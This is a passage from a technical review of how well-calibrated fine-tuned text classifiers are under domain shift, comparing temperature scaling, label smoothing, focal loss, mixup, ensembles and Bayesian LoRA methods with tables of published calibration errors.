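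That 2025 study, which covers only images, tested a simpler approach. It added photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. The textures were unrelated to the eight tasks, which included reading mammograms and chest X-rays. Methods fitted with them were still better calibrated under shift than the same methods fitted without them, and plain temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent. However, adding textures made in-domain calibration clearly worse on several datasets, and the advantage under shift disappeared for ensembles.

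The same method could be tried with text. Chen and colleagues' RoBERTa model gave strings of random words 96% confidence, so adding such strings to the data used to fit the temperature, with equal probabilities as their target, would surely raise it. But the size of the increase would not depend on the classifier's accuracy on the source where it will be used. A model trained on film reviews that is slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews would end up underconfident.

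Ideally, the temperature would rise only for unfamiliar inputs. Li and Hoiem tried this by letting *T* grow with a score for how novel each image looked. When they fitted the extra term on in-domain data, it was usually zero, probably because the validation images contained too little novelty to learn from. The method worked well when they added some images from the new source. In classifying faces by gender, with new age groups as the new source, the method had a log loss of 0.297, against 0.328 for an ordinary temperature fitted on the same mixture.

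### Estimating the new accuracy

Mattei and Loureiro describe a method from Clarté and colleagues that picks the temperature *T* at which mean confidence equals accuracy. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, and mean confidence can be computed without labels. A developer with a good estimate of accuracy on the new source could therefore run the classifier on unlabelled text from it and raise *T* until mean confidence matched the estimate.

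The estimate is hard to get. The simplest label-free estimate is the classifier's own mean confidence, which always gives *T* = 1. Any other estimate needs an assumption about how the new source behaves, since Afrin and Shihab's single-text example shows that no method works without one. Any error in the estimate also carries over to the ECE, so an estimate that is 5 points off leaves an ECE of at least 5 points.

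Published results for the same model and the same shift vary too much to be a safe source of accuracy estimates. For BERT-base trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured an accuracy of 75.5%, Desai and Durrett 73.5%, and Dan and Roth 69.9%. A developer who assumed 75.5% for a model whose accuracy was 69.9% would be left with at least 5.6 points of calibration error, more than BERT had on MNLI with the temperature fitted on SNLI.

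## Label smoothing, mixup and other training changes

Developers can change how they train a classifier instead of correcting it afterwards. Besides joint masked-word training, the main options are changing the labels (label smoothing), the loss (focal loss) or the training examples (mixup).

### What label smoothing does to confidence

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the correct label a target of 100%. With *K* labels, label smoothing lowers this target to 1 − α and splits α equally among the other *K* − 1 labels. Desai and Durrett use α = 0.1, so with three labels the correct one gets 90% and the others get 5% each.

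With label smoothing, ever larger logits no longer keep lowering the loss. If the two wrong labels share the remaining probability equally, the smoothed loss falls from 0.43 at 80% confidence in the correct label to 0.39 at 90%, then rises to 0.54 at 99% and 0.76 at 99.9%. It is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by ln 18, or about 2.9, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows.

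Many texts don't fully determine their label. Suppose a label is correct for a share π of texts like the one in question. Its target is then 1 − α with probability π and α/(*K* − 1) otherwise, and the loss is lowest when the classifier's probability equals the average target:

$$(1-\alpha)\pi + \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{K-1} \;=\; \pi - \frac{\alpha K}{K-1}\left(\pi - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Label smoothing pulls every probability towards 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of labels. At α = 0.1, it removes 20% of the distance to 1/*K* with two labels, 15% with three and 13% with four. With three labels, a true probability of 90% becomes 81.5%. A classifier that learned its smoothed targets perfectly would therefore be underconfident on data from its training domain.

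The formula is linear, so it also applies to mean confidence. The first column of figures below takes a classifier that is calibrated before smoothing, with the accuracy of Desai and Durrett's unsmoothed model, and gives its predicted underconfidence afterwards. The other columns give the ECEs they measured, in points:

| Data | Model | Predicted underconfidence | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing | ECE, smoothing and temperature scaling |
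|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 8.5 | 2.54 | 7.12 | 8.37 |
| | RoBERTa | 8.7 | 1.93 | 6.38 | 8.70 |
| QQP | BERT | 8.1 | 2.71 | 6.33 | 8.16 |
| | RoBERTa | 8.2 | 2.33 | 6.11 | 8.69 |
| SWAG | BERT | 7.3 | 2.49 | 10.01 | 10.89 |
| | RoBERTa | 7.7 | 1.76 | 8.81 | 11.40 |

On SNLI and QQP, the error with smoothing is about 1 to 2 points lower than the formula predicts, mostly because the unsmoothed models were slightly overconfident. The formula doesn't explain the larger errors on SWAG.

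Smoothing can also improve in-domain calibration if the classifier starts out overconfident enough. On Kong and colleagues' six small training sets, BERT had an ECE of 6.7 to 11.6 points, and smoothing reduced this to 3.6 to 6.2. They chose an α of 0.05 or 0.1 based on validation ECE, whereas Desai and Durrett used 0.1 throughout.

### Smoothed classifiers on new sources

An underconfident classifier has some room for its accuracy to fall. Desai and Durrett found that smoothing lowered out-of-domain ECE in five of six cases:

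| New source | Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 4.05 |
| | RoBERTa | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| TwitterPPDB | BERT | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | 5.78 |
| | RoBERTa | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 5.31 |
| HellaSWAG | BERT | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 5.34 |
| | RoBERTa | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.23 |

RoBERTa on MNLI is the exception, but the rise from 3.62 to 4.50 may be chance. The unsmoothed model's standard deviation over the five runs is 3.2 points, according to *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022), which reprints these averages.

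Temperature scaling is a fairer comparison than no correction, because it takes very little computation. Compared with an ordinary classifier whose temperature was fitted on in-domain data, smoothing is clearly better only on HellaSWAG. On MNLI it does no better for BERT and worse for RoBERTa, and on Twitter it does better for one model and worse for the other. The case for smoothing in this experiment therefore depends on HellaSWAG, an adversarially filtered dataset whose two halves gave very different results even without smoothing.

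Dan and Roth provide stronger support. They applied the same α to their six models, and each cell below gives the figure without smoothing and then with it:

| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI ECE | TwitterPPDB accuracy (%) | TwitterPPDB ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 47.73 → 56.57 | 19.64 → 3.65 | 85.95 → 85.57 | 8.89 → 5.07 |
| BERT-mini | 56.57 → 61.83 | 15.61 → 6.17 | 86.34 → 88.08 | 10.03 → 5.28 |
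| BERT-small | 57.61 → 63.91 | 14.55 → 6.82 | 86.94 → 88.32 | 9.01 → 6.32 |
| BERT-medium | 63.13 → 66.76 | 15.43 → 6.91 | 86.58 → 89.24 | 8.84 → 5.37 |
| ALBERT | 67.09 → 68.59 | 8.36 → 4.18 | 86.86 → 87.97 | 8.05 → 6.78 |
| BERT-base | 69.88 → 71.35 | 7.25 → 4.98 | 87.35 → 90.22 | 7.59 → 7.06 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all twelve cases, and it beat the in-domain temperature in eleven of them, all except BERT-base on MNLI. Accuracy on the new source also rose in eleven cases. That matters for calibration, since every point of extra accuracy removes a point of overconfidence. (The gain for BERT-tiny on MNLI may be a copying error. Its smoothed accuracy, 56.57%, is identical to the unsmoothed figure for BERT-mini one row below.)

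It is unclear whether developers can count on the gain in accuracy. In Park and Caragea's table, smoothing lowers BERT's accuracy by about 1.5 points on MNLI, 3 on SNLI and 4.5 on SWAG, but raises it by 2 points on HellaSWAG. They attribute their figures for ordinary and smoothed models to Desai and Durrett, whose paper gives no accuracies for smoothed models, so the α used for smoothing is also uncertain. In Kong and colleagues' in-domain experiments, smoothing changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction. Only Dan and Roth report a large effect, and they don't explain it.

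### Does smoothing only subtract a fixed amount?

A sceptic could argue that label smoothing simply lowers confidence by roughly 8 points on all text, familiar or not, and helps only where accuracy happens to drop by a similar amount. If so, a developer could apply the smoothing formula directly to an ordinary classifier's probabilities instead of retraining, without changing any predicted label.

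Desai and Durrett's results allow a rough test. If an unsmoothed model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, as the earlier bound implies. The formula then predicts its mean confidence after smoothing. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the predicted gap assumes that accuracy stays the same:

| New source | Model | Mean confidence before | Predicted after | Accuracy | Predicted gap | Measured ECE after smoothing |
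|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 80.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 3.74 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.4 | 75.0 | 78.8 | −3.7 | 4.50 |
| TwitterPPDB | BERT | 96.1 | 86.9 | 87.6 | −0.7 | 6.30 |
| | RoBERTa | 96.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 | +0.3 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG | BERT | 47.1 | 44.2 | 34.5 | +9.7 | 5.73 |
| | RoBERTa | 53.6 | 49.8 | 41.7 | +8.1 | 2.14 |

The objection fits the MNLI results well. For RoBERTa, simple subtraction would turn slight overconfidence into 3.7 points of underconfidence, which is close to the measured error. BERT's measured error is higher than predicted, but errors in opposite directions could explain the higher value even if the gap were zero.

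On HellaSWAG, by contrast, subtraction would leave RoBERTa overconfident by 8 points, so its ECE would be at least 8, but the measured ECE is 2. Accuracy would have had to rise by about 6 points to make up the difference. In Park and Caragea's table, BERT's accuracy rises by 2 points, which explains only half of its own discrepancy. A mild temperature can't explain the result either, since the one fitted on SWAG barely helped the ordinary RoBERTa model. So smoothing seems to have changed how the network responds to these questions in some unknown way, as well as shrinking its probabilities.

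On Twitter, subtraction predicts that nearly all of RoBERTa's overconfidence should disappear, but ECE fell by less than a point. The change in label frequencies may again partly explain the gap.

The sceptic is therefore wrong about HellaSWAG but has a point about choosing α. A two-label sentiment classifier with 94% accuracy on both film and restaurant reviews loses no accuracy under the shift. If it was calibrated before, smoothing at 0.1 would leave it underconfident by almost 9 points on both. The developer can't tell from the training data whether accuracy will fall in a new domain.

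### Why temperature scaling made smoothed models worse

Temperature scaling raised Desai and Durrett's in-domain ECE for all six label-smoothed models, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. It should have corrected the models' in-domain underconfidence. For example, if a three-label classifier is right 90% of the time and gives 81.5% confidence, the right temperature is about 0.75. Desai and Durrett report the increase but don't explain it.

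The most likely explanation is that the temperature was fitted to the smoothed labels. The best confidence would then be the smoothed target, so scaling would push the classifier towards the underconfidence that the formula predicts. On SNLI and QQP, the ECEs after scaling are 8.37, 8.70, 8.16 and 8.69, against predictions of 8.5, 8.7, 8.1 and 8.2. This agreement is unlikely to be chance, although SWAG again doesn't fit and the paper doesn't state which labels the temperature search used.

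The results on Twitter are consistent with this. Scaling cut the smoothed RoBERTa model's error there from 8.91 to 5.31 but raised it on Quora. That would make sense if scaling lowered confidence and the model was underconfident on Quora but still overconfident on Twitter.

A developer who applies label smoothing and then temperature scaling should fit the temperature on the unsmoothed labels and allow values below 1, which the safeguard against perfect small samples would forbid. But a temperature of 0.75 raises confidence on every source. It would repair in-domain calibration but undo part of the improvement that smoothing made elsewhere, so a single temperature can't calibrate the classifier on both sources unless its accuracy on them is similar.

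A generative language model classifies by producing a label word, and its softmax covers the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and α = 0.1, each wrong token gets a target of one in a million. If the developer then keeps only the label words' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, a label with a true probability of 90% returns to 90%, because smoothing reduced every label word's probability by the same proportion. Smoothing still limits the gap between logits, but to 13.7 instead of 2.9. To get the effect measured on BERT, the developer has to spread α over the label words alone.

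### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the original labels and gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. If *p* is the probability of the correct label, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p,$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy when γ = 0. Xiao and colleagues set γ to 5 when *p* is below 20% and to 3 otherwise:

| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
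|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.087 |
| 78.6% | 0.24 | 0.0024 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.000006 |

Raising the predicted probability of the correct class from 78.6% to 95% cuts cross-entropy by 0.19 but focal loss by only 0.002, so training with focal loss does little to make correct answers more confident.

Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probability doesn't minimize it. If one of two labels is correct 90% of the time, the loss with these settings is lowest when the classifier gives that label a probability of about 65%. This lowers confidence far more than label smoothing at 0.1 does, and a classifier that reached this minimum would be badly underconfident in-domain.

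Xiao and colleagues nevertheless recommend focal loss. They fine-tuned BERT-base on their three tasks with five losses: cross-entropy, the Brier score, focal loss, label smoothing, and cross-entropy plus MMCE, a proxy for calibration error that can be minimised directly during training. Focal loss had competitively low ECE in-domain and out-of-domain on all three tasks. Label smoothing and MMCE also did better than cross-entropy. The models trained with label smoothing or the Brier score were better calibrated out-of-domain than in-domain, as one would expect if they were underconfident in-domain.

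The low in-domain ECE suggests that the networks did not come close to the loss's true minimum. When a network has nearly memorised its training set, the labels are effectively certain, and the confidence that minimises the loss on them is much higher than 65%. If so, focal loss works by offsetting overfitting, and it may need a smaller γ when the training set is large or training is short.

Xiao and colleagues base part of their case for focal loss on how well confidence separates texts from a new source from in-domain texts, which is different from calibration. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of the new-source texts fall below, then count the in-domain texts that also fall below it. Focal loss produced the fewest of these false alarms. But this measure rewards low confidence on unfamiliar text even when the classifier labels it correctly. They suggest that false alarms were frequent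 on sentiment and inference because accuracy held up under the shift in those tasks.

*The Devil Is in the Margin* (2022) finds that label smoothing and focal loss both implicitly constrain all the logits to be equal, so their gradients keep pushing the model towards an uninformative output. Its alternative penalises only the amount by which differences between logits exceed a chosen margin. The paper reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy on image and language benchmarks. The margin limits the most extreme confidences and leaves moderate ones alone, but the developer still has to choose it without knowing how accurate the classifier will be on a new source.

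### Mixup

Mixup trains on blends of two examples. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and mixes both inputs and labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With λ = 0.7, mixup combines an entailment pair and a contradiction pair into one example whose target is 70% entailment and 30% contradiction. Words can't be averaged, so mixup combines vectors, either the word vectors that enter the encoder or the features from its last layer. Park and Caragea draw λ from a Beta(0.4, 0.4) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1, so most blends are close to one of the originals.

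They tested both versions and a guided version of their own, using the three usual dataset pairs. Each cell gives BERT's ECE before and after scaling with an in-domain temperature:

| Training | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.03 → 3.61 | 2.71 → 0.97 | 8.51 → 7.15 | 2.49 → 0.85 | 12.62 → 12.83 |
| Mixup, word vectors | 7.73 → 3.18 | 19.51 → 3.56 | 9.04 → 3.36 | 11.70 → 5.03 | 7.08 → 2.08 | 10.93 → 4.24 |
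| Mixup, last-layer features | 3.17 → 1.77 | 12.92 → 2.34 | 8.55 → 6.11 | 12.10 → 7.98 | 5.18 → 1.09 | 9.82 → 5.12 |
| Guided mixup | 1.29 → 0.77 | 2.73 → 3.50 | 2.05 → 1.02 | 5.69 → 3.16 | 2.01 → 0.81 | 5.49 → 4.11 |

Without temperature scaling, standard mixup made calibration worse everywhere except on HellaSWAG. Underconfidence, the expected effect of soft labels, can't explain all of the word-vector model's calibration error of 10.93 points on HellaSWAG. The model's accuracy there was 33.2%, and confidence on a four-choice question is never below 25%, so underconfidence could account for at most 8.2 points. A temperature fitted on SWAG removed most of the error. That temperature must have lowered confidence, so the model was probably overconfident on SWAG too.

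This also explains why mixup and temperature scaling work well together. Unlike ordinary BERT, the mixup model needs a substantial correction on SWAG, and the same correction helps on HellaSWAG. However, mixing word vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by more than 4 points on both SWAG and MNLI.

Standard mixup did better in other experiments. It lowered in-domain ECE on all six tasks that Kong and colleagues tested, and it did well on HellaSWAG in He and colleagues' comparison. Its effect on a new task is hard to predict because these experiments differ in their settings and in how well calibrated the models were without mixup.

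Park and Caragea's guided version chooses which examples to blend:

1. Fine-tune a model once. After each pass through the data, record for every example how far the correct label's logit exceeds the largest other logit, and average this margin over the passes.
2. Split the training set at the median margin into an easy half and a hard half.
3. Fine-tune again. For each example, compute how strongly the loss responds to each logit, and use the absolute values as the example's signature.
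4. In the other half, find the examples with the most similar and the least similar signatures.
5. Blend the example with each of the two, and add up the losses with weights of 0.8 for the original and 0.1 for each blend.

Blending similar examples should help in-domain calibration, and blending dissimilar ones should produce inputs that resemble unfamiliar text. Guided mixup lowered BERT's ECE on all six datasets without temperature scaling and kept accuracy within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning. With RoBERTa, its ECE was 1.41 on MNLI, 3.94 on TwitterPPDB and 2.40 on HellaSWAG. Adding label smoothing to guided mixup usually lowered BERT's ECE slightly more, for example to 4.26 on HellaSWAG.

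The results are among the best for these shifts, but the explanation doesn't hold for paraphrase detection. For cross-entropy, each logit's entry in the signature is the difference between the label's probability and its target. With two labels, the two entries are always equal in size, so every signature points in the same direction and all pairs of examples are equally similar. If the code follows the published description, the choice of "most similar" and "most dissimilar" on QQP is arbitrary. Yet dropping the dissimilar blends raised BERT's ECE on TwitterPPDB from 5.37 to 8.33, and dropping the similar ones raised it to 7.67. The number of blends or variation between runs must account for these increases.

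The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning isn't quite like for like either. Park and Caragea took the results for ordinary fine-tuning from Desai and Durrett and describe their own settings as the same, but they list the two learning rates in reverse, with the lower one for BERT.

### Kong and colleagues' two regularisers

Kong and colleagues object that a blend of two distant texts may not resemble any real text. They treat the vectors of real texts as lying on a surface, or manifold, and add two terms to the loss, one for artificial examples on the surface and one for artificial examples off it.

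For the first term, they take a training text and pick a random partner from the same batch. They add a little noise to the text's word vectors, then move the vectors one small step in the direction that brings the text's features closer to the partner's. No coordinate may end up more than 0.0001 from where it began. The target is 90% the text's own label and 10% the partner's.

For the second term, they again add noise but step in the direction that most increases the classification loss, and ten times as far. The classifier has to give these points nearly equal probabilities for all labels. Both terms have the same weight as the ordinary loss.

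In-domain, the combination had the lowest ECE on five of six tasks:

| Training or correction | News, 15 labels | News, 20 | Science, 100 | Science, 134 | Yahoo, 8 | Yahoo, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 9.24 | 11.61 | 6.81 | 6.74 | 10.11 | 10.54 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.42 | 8.17 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.18 | 4.24 |
| Label smoothing | 4.35 | 6.15 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.89 | 3.61 |
| Mixup, word vectors | 5.98 | 9.02 | 4.72 | 4.21 | 4.60 | 5.18 |
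| Entropy penalty | 7.16 | 6.10 | 3.74 | 3.35 | 3.42 | 2.96 |
| Both regularisers | 3.69 | 4.43 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.42 |

The entropy penalty discourages confident outputs regardless of the text. It performs nearly as well as the full method on four of the six tasks, which suggests that much of the gain comes from discouraging confidence and less from the geometry.

The first regulariser is also closer to label smoothing than it looks. If a step of 0.0001 hardly changes the network's output, the classifier is effectively trained on the same text twice, once with a target of 100% and once with 90%. On average that is 5% smoothing, spread over the labels in proportion to their frequency. Consistent with this, the first regulariser used alone with this step size had an ECE of 4.48 on the 15-label task and 6.76 on the 20-label one, compared with 4.35 and 6.15 for label smoothing. With steps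 a hundred times larger, its ECE fell to 2.77 and 5.00 and accuracy rose by about a point on both tasks, so the direction of the step does seem to matter once the step is long enough.

The second regulariser addresses unseen classes. Kong and colleagues flag every text whose confidence is below some threshold, score how well this picks out texts from unseen classes, and average the score over thresholds up to 50%. When a newsgroup classifier received film reviews, the average score was 21.7 with ordinary BERT, 43.9 with only the first regulariser and 63.9 with both. Posts from five held-out newsgroups were much harder to detect, and the score rose from 2.7 with ordinary BERT to 9.7 with both regularisers.

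Kong and colleagues didn't test on a new source with the same labels, where flat probabilities are the wrong target, so it is unclear whether the second regulariser would improve calibration there or make the classifier underconfident. During tuning, the classifier did become underconfident when they placed the artificial points too close to real texts, and in-domain ECE rose sharply.

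## Ensembles and Bayesian fine-tuning

Label smoothing and focal loss discourage high confidence on every training text, whereas ensembles and Bayesian methods are meant to lower confidence only where the prediction depends on accidents of training, such as the order of the examples. If a developer fine-tunes the same model five times and the five classifiers disagree about a text, the training data evidently didn't determine its label.

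### When averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble averages its members' probabilities for each label and predicts the label with the highest average. Suppose each of five inference classifiers gives 90% to one label and 5% to each of the others:

| Members' answers | Average for entailment | Average for neutral | Average for contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three entailment, two neutral | 56% | 39% | 5% |
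| Five entailment | 90% | 5% | 5% |

If the correct label is neutral, the ensemble is wrong in both rows, but its confidence drops only where the members disagree. Averaging does not reduce an error that every member makes.

More generally, if member *m* of *M* gives label *k* the probability $p_k^{(m)}$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_k^{(m)}.$$

An ensemble's confidence equals its members' average confidence whenever they all choose the same label, so it is lower than that average only on texts where they choose different labels.

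Averaging can make in-domain calibration worse. If every member is calibrated, their mean confidence equals their mean accuracy. The ensemble's confidence is lower than this mean wherever the members disagree, and its accuracy is usually a little higher, so it ends up underconfident. As with label smoothing, accuracy can then fall somewhat on a new source before the ensemble becomes overconfident. The ensemble's Brier score, however, is never worse than the average of its members' scores.

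### From networks trained from scratch to fine-tuned encoders

The reputation of ensembles comes from tests on networks without pretraining. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as showing that ensembles are very effective under shift. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, rank ensembles among the two best methods for image classifiers, though they tested unseen classes rather than familiar classes from a new source.

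Fine-tuned encoders gave a different result. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, temperature scaling ranked first, test-time dropout second and five-member ensembles third, while a variational last layer increased ECE. For test-time dropout, they kept randomly switching off units, which developers normally do only in training, and averaged the predictions from ten passes over each text. The variational layer learns the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each weight in the classification layer, instead of a single value. They averaged its predictions over 50 random draws of the weights.

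Ensembles made fewer mistakes than single models, as expected. On HellaSWAG, dropout and the variational layer also reduced mistakes, but they made the probabilities sharper and usually left the models overconfident.

### The shared checkpoint

Xiao and colleagues suggest that ensembles did less well than in the 2019 study because all five members started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so their errors were strongly correlated. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the ranking. Test-time dropout reduced ECE more than the ensembles did, even though its ten passes share all the fine-tuned weights as well as the checkpoint. Perhaps the dropout noise makes each pass less confident, whereas each ensemble member is as confident as an ordinary classifier.

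LoRA ensembles offer a way to examine the explanation, because their members share even more: the pretrained weights stay frozen throughout. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, trained ten LoRA corrections for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on each of two sets of four-choice science questions:

| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy, one model → ten | ECE, one model → ten |
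|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 60.1% → 62.3% | 36.3 → 24.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 69.5% → 71.2% | 20.9 → 17.5 |

Assuming the models were overconfident in every bin, averaging lowered mean confidence by almost 10 points on ARC-Challenge but by less than 2 on OpenBookQA. Ensemble members that start from the same checkpoint can therefore still disagree. The models trained for the same number of steps on each dataset, so they went through the smaller ARC-Challenge about 18 times and OpenBookQA four times. More passes over fewer questions may have given the members more opportunity to overfit in different ways.

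The ensemble members still make most of their mistakes on the same questions. If ten models were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, spread evenly over the three wrong options, the most common answer would be right more than 90% of the time, but the ensemble's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 62.3%.

These shared mistakes needn't come from the checkpoint, because the members also trained on the same questions, and some questions are hard for any model of this size. A proper test would compare three ensembles of equal size whose members have similar individual accuracy. The members would start from different checkpoints in the first ensemble, train on different samples of the data in the second, and differ only in the initial weights of the classification layer in the third. Xiao and colleagues used a single checkpoint for each ensemble, so their results can't separate these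 causes.

How a developer trains each member may also matter more than the number of members. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that, in most of its experiments, a single network trained with LoRA was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 separately trained networks. Raising the LoRA rank too far made calibration worse again.

### Calibrating the members and distilling the ensemble

A developer can apply temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging. Suppose one member gives the first of two labels a probability of 99%, and another gives the second label 70%. The average favours the first label, with 64.5%. If temperature scaling lowers the first member's confidence to 65% and leaves the other's unchanged, the average favours the second label, with 52.5%. Scaling first prevents an overconfident member from dominating the average. It can also change the predicted label, which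 scaling a two-label average afterwards cannot do.

Distillation replaces the ensemble with a single model, so only one model has to run after training. The developer trains this model, the student, on the usual labels and on the probabilities produced by the ensemble, its teacher. With *N* ensemble members, this takes about *N* + 1 training runs in total.

Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal tested both ideas with RoBERTa-base and ensembles of just two members. They used classification datasets from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and tested each model on its own dataset and on others for the same kind of task. The results are averages over tasks, with the Brier score multiplied by 100:

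| Model | ECE in-domain | ECE out-of-domain | Brier out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5.80 | 19.30 | 29.00 |
| Two-member ensemble | 6.10 | 16.61 | 27.60 |
| One model, temperature-scaled | 4.39 | 16.35 | 27.53 |
| Two scaled members, averaged | 4.51 | 15.39 | 26.71 |
| Student of the unscaled ensemble | 6.13 | 19.89 | 29.50 |
| Student of one scaled model | 5.90 | 17.40 | 27.96 |
| Student of the scaled ensemble | 5.66 | 17.17 | 28.08 |
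| The same, with a tuned teacher temperature | 4.93 | 15.52 | 27.21 |

Even an ensemble of two members from one checkpoint reduced out-of-domain ECE by 2.7 points, about as much as temperature scaling did. Combining ensembling with temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE and Brier score on new sources. This result favours ensembles more than Xiao and colleagues' ranking does. However, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal used a variant of temperature scaling that replaces the single temperature with learned values, so the comparison isn't quite the same. They also tested severe shifts. For example, they had to merge "neutral" and "contradiction" to test three-label models on two-label inference datasets.

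The distillation results are less encouraging for ensembles. The student of the unscaled ensemble was slightly worse calibrated out-of-domain than an ordinary model. Nearly all the benefit came from scaling the teacher's temperature, since adding a second member to a scaled teacher improved the student's ECE by only 0.2 points and made its Brier score slightly worse.

This is probably because the student learns from the training texts, which the ensemble's members have already fitted. The members rarely disagree on those texts, so the student sees little of the disagreement that would appear on unfamiliar text. Temperature scaling flattens the teacher's probabilities even on the training texts, so the student in effect trains on smoothed labels. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal's summary figures are consistent with this. Across their measures, a median of 41% of the improvement from ensembling reached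 the student, compared with 111% for temperature scaling.

### LoRA ensembles

A company may struggle to keep even one large language model in memory, let alone an ensemble of five. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, therefore keep a single copy of the pretrained model and train a separate LoRA correction for each ensemble member. For Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, each correction has about 6 million, less than a thousandth of the model's size. Wang and colleagues report that LoRA ensembles consistently improve accuracy and uncertainty estimates, both alone and combined with other regularisation. An ensemble of ten still requires ten training runs and ten passes over every test text.

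*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes results for an ensemble of three. The models trained on OpenBookQA and then answered questions from ARC and from MMLU's chemistry and physics exams:

| Test data | Accuracy, one → three | ECE, one → three |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (in-domain) | 82.5% → 83.5% | 13.9 → 10.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.6% → 76.1% | 17.4 → 13.7 |
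| ARC-Challenge | 69.5% → 69.4% | 23.1 → 19.1 |
| MMLU chemistry | 39.3% → 38.3% | 22.6 → 15.9 |
| MMLU physics | 29.0% → 29.0% | 29.4 → 20.9 |

In physics, accuracy didn't change, so the 8.5-point drop in ECE must have come from changes in the predicted probabilities. The members evidently disagreed on many questions they couldn't answer. But a calibration error of 21 points remained on questions where the ensemble did little better than guessing.

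### Laplace-LoRA

An ensemble tries a few sets of weights that fit the training data. Bayesian methods instead describe a whole distribution over the plausible weights, called the posterior, and average predictions over it. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, do this only for the LoRA weights, after ordinary fine-tuning has finished. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the fine-tuned weights $\hat\theta$:

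$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\hat\theta,\ (F + \lambda I)^{-1}\bigr)$$

The matrix *F* measures how tightly the training data constrain the weights in each direction, and λ sets how far they can stray where the data say little. For a new text, let *J* hold the rates at which the logits change with the weights. If the logits change roughly in proportion to the weights, they follow a normal distribution too, with covariance

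$$J\,(F + \lambda I)^{-1} J^\top.$$

The method draws random logits from this distribution, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the resulting probabilities.

The logits vary most when they depend on weights that the training data constrain only weakly. Suppose a two-label classifier's logits differ by 3 for each of two texts, which gives 95.3% confidence. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1 for the first text, averaging the predicted probabilities over this variation lowers confidence to about 93%. If the standard deviation is 3 for the second, confidence falls to about 81%. A single temperature would give both texts the same confidence, whereas Laplace-LoRA can lower it more for the second.

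Unlike temperature scaling, Laplace-LoRA doesn't need a separate validation set, because Yang and colleagues choose λ from the training data. This can matter a lot when labels are scarce. A full matrix *F* for 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries, so they approximate it layer by layer with much smaller matrices.

### Learning the spread of the weights

Several later methods choose the spread of the weights differently. *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a spread for every entry of *A* in LoRA's correction *BA* during fine-tuning. Its training objective rewards random draws of the weights that predict the training labels well, and penalises departure from a standard normal distribution. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* introduces ScalaBL, which puts a short random vector between *B* and *A* instead. For a rank of 8 and inputs with 4,096 entries, ScalaBL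 learns eight spreads per matrix, compared with 32,768 for BLoB.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes TFB, which adds as much noise to a trained LoRA adapter as it can while hardly changing the model's performance on a reference dataset. For a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, TFB reduced ECE on chemistry questions from 32.5 points to 14.6 and log loss from 1.91 to 1.39. This removed much of the harm done by overconfidence, but the resulting probabilities scored no better than assigning 25% to each of the four options, which also gives a log loss of 1.39.

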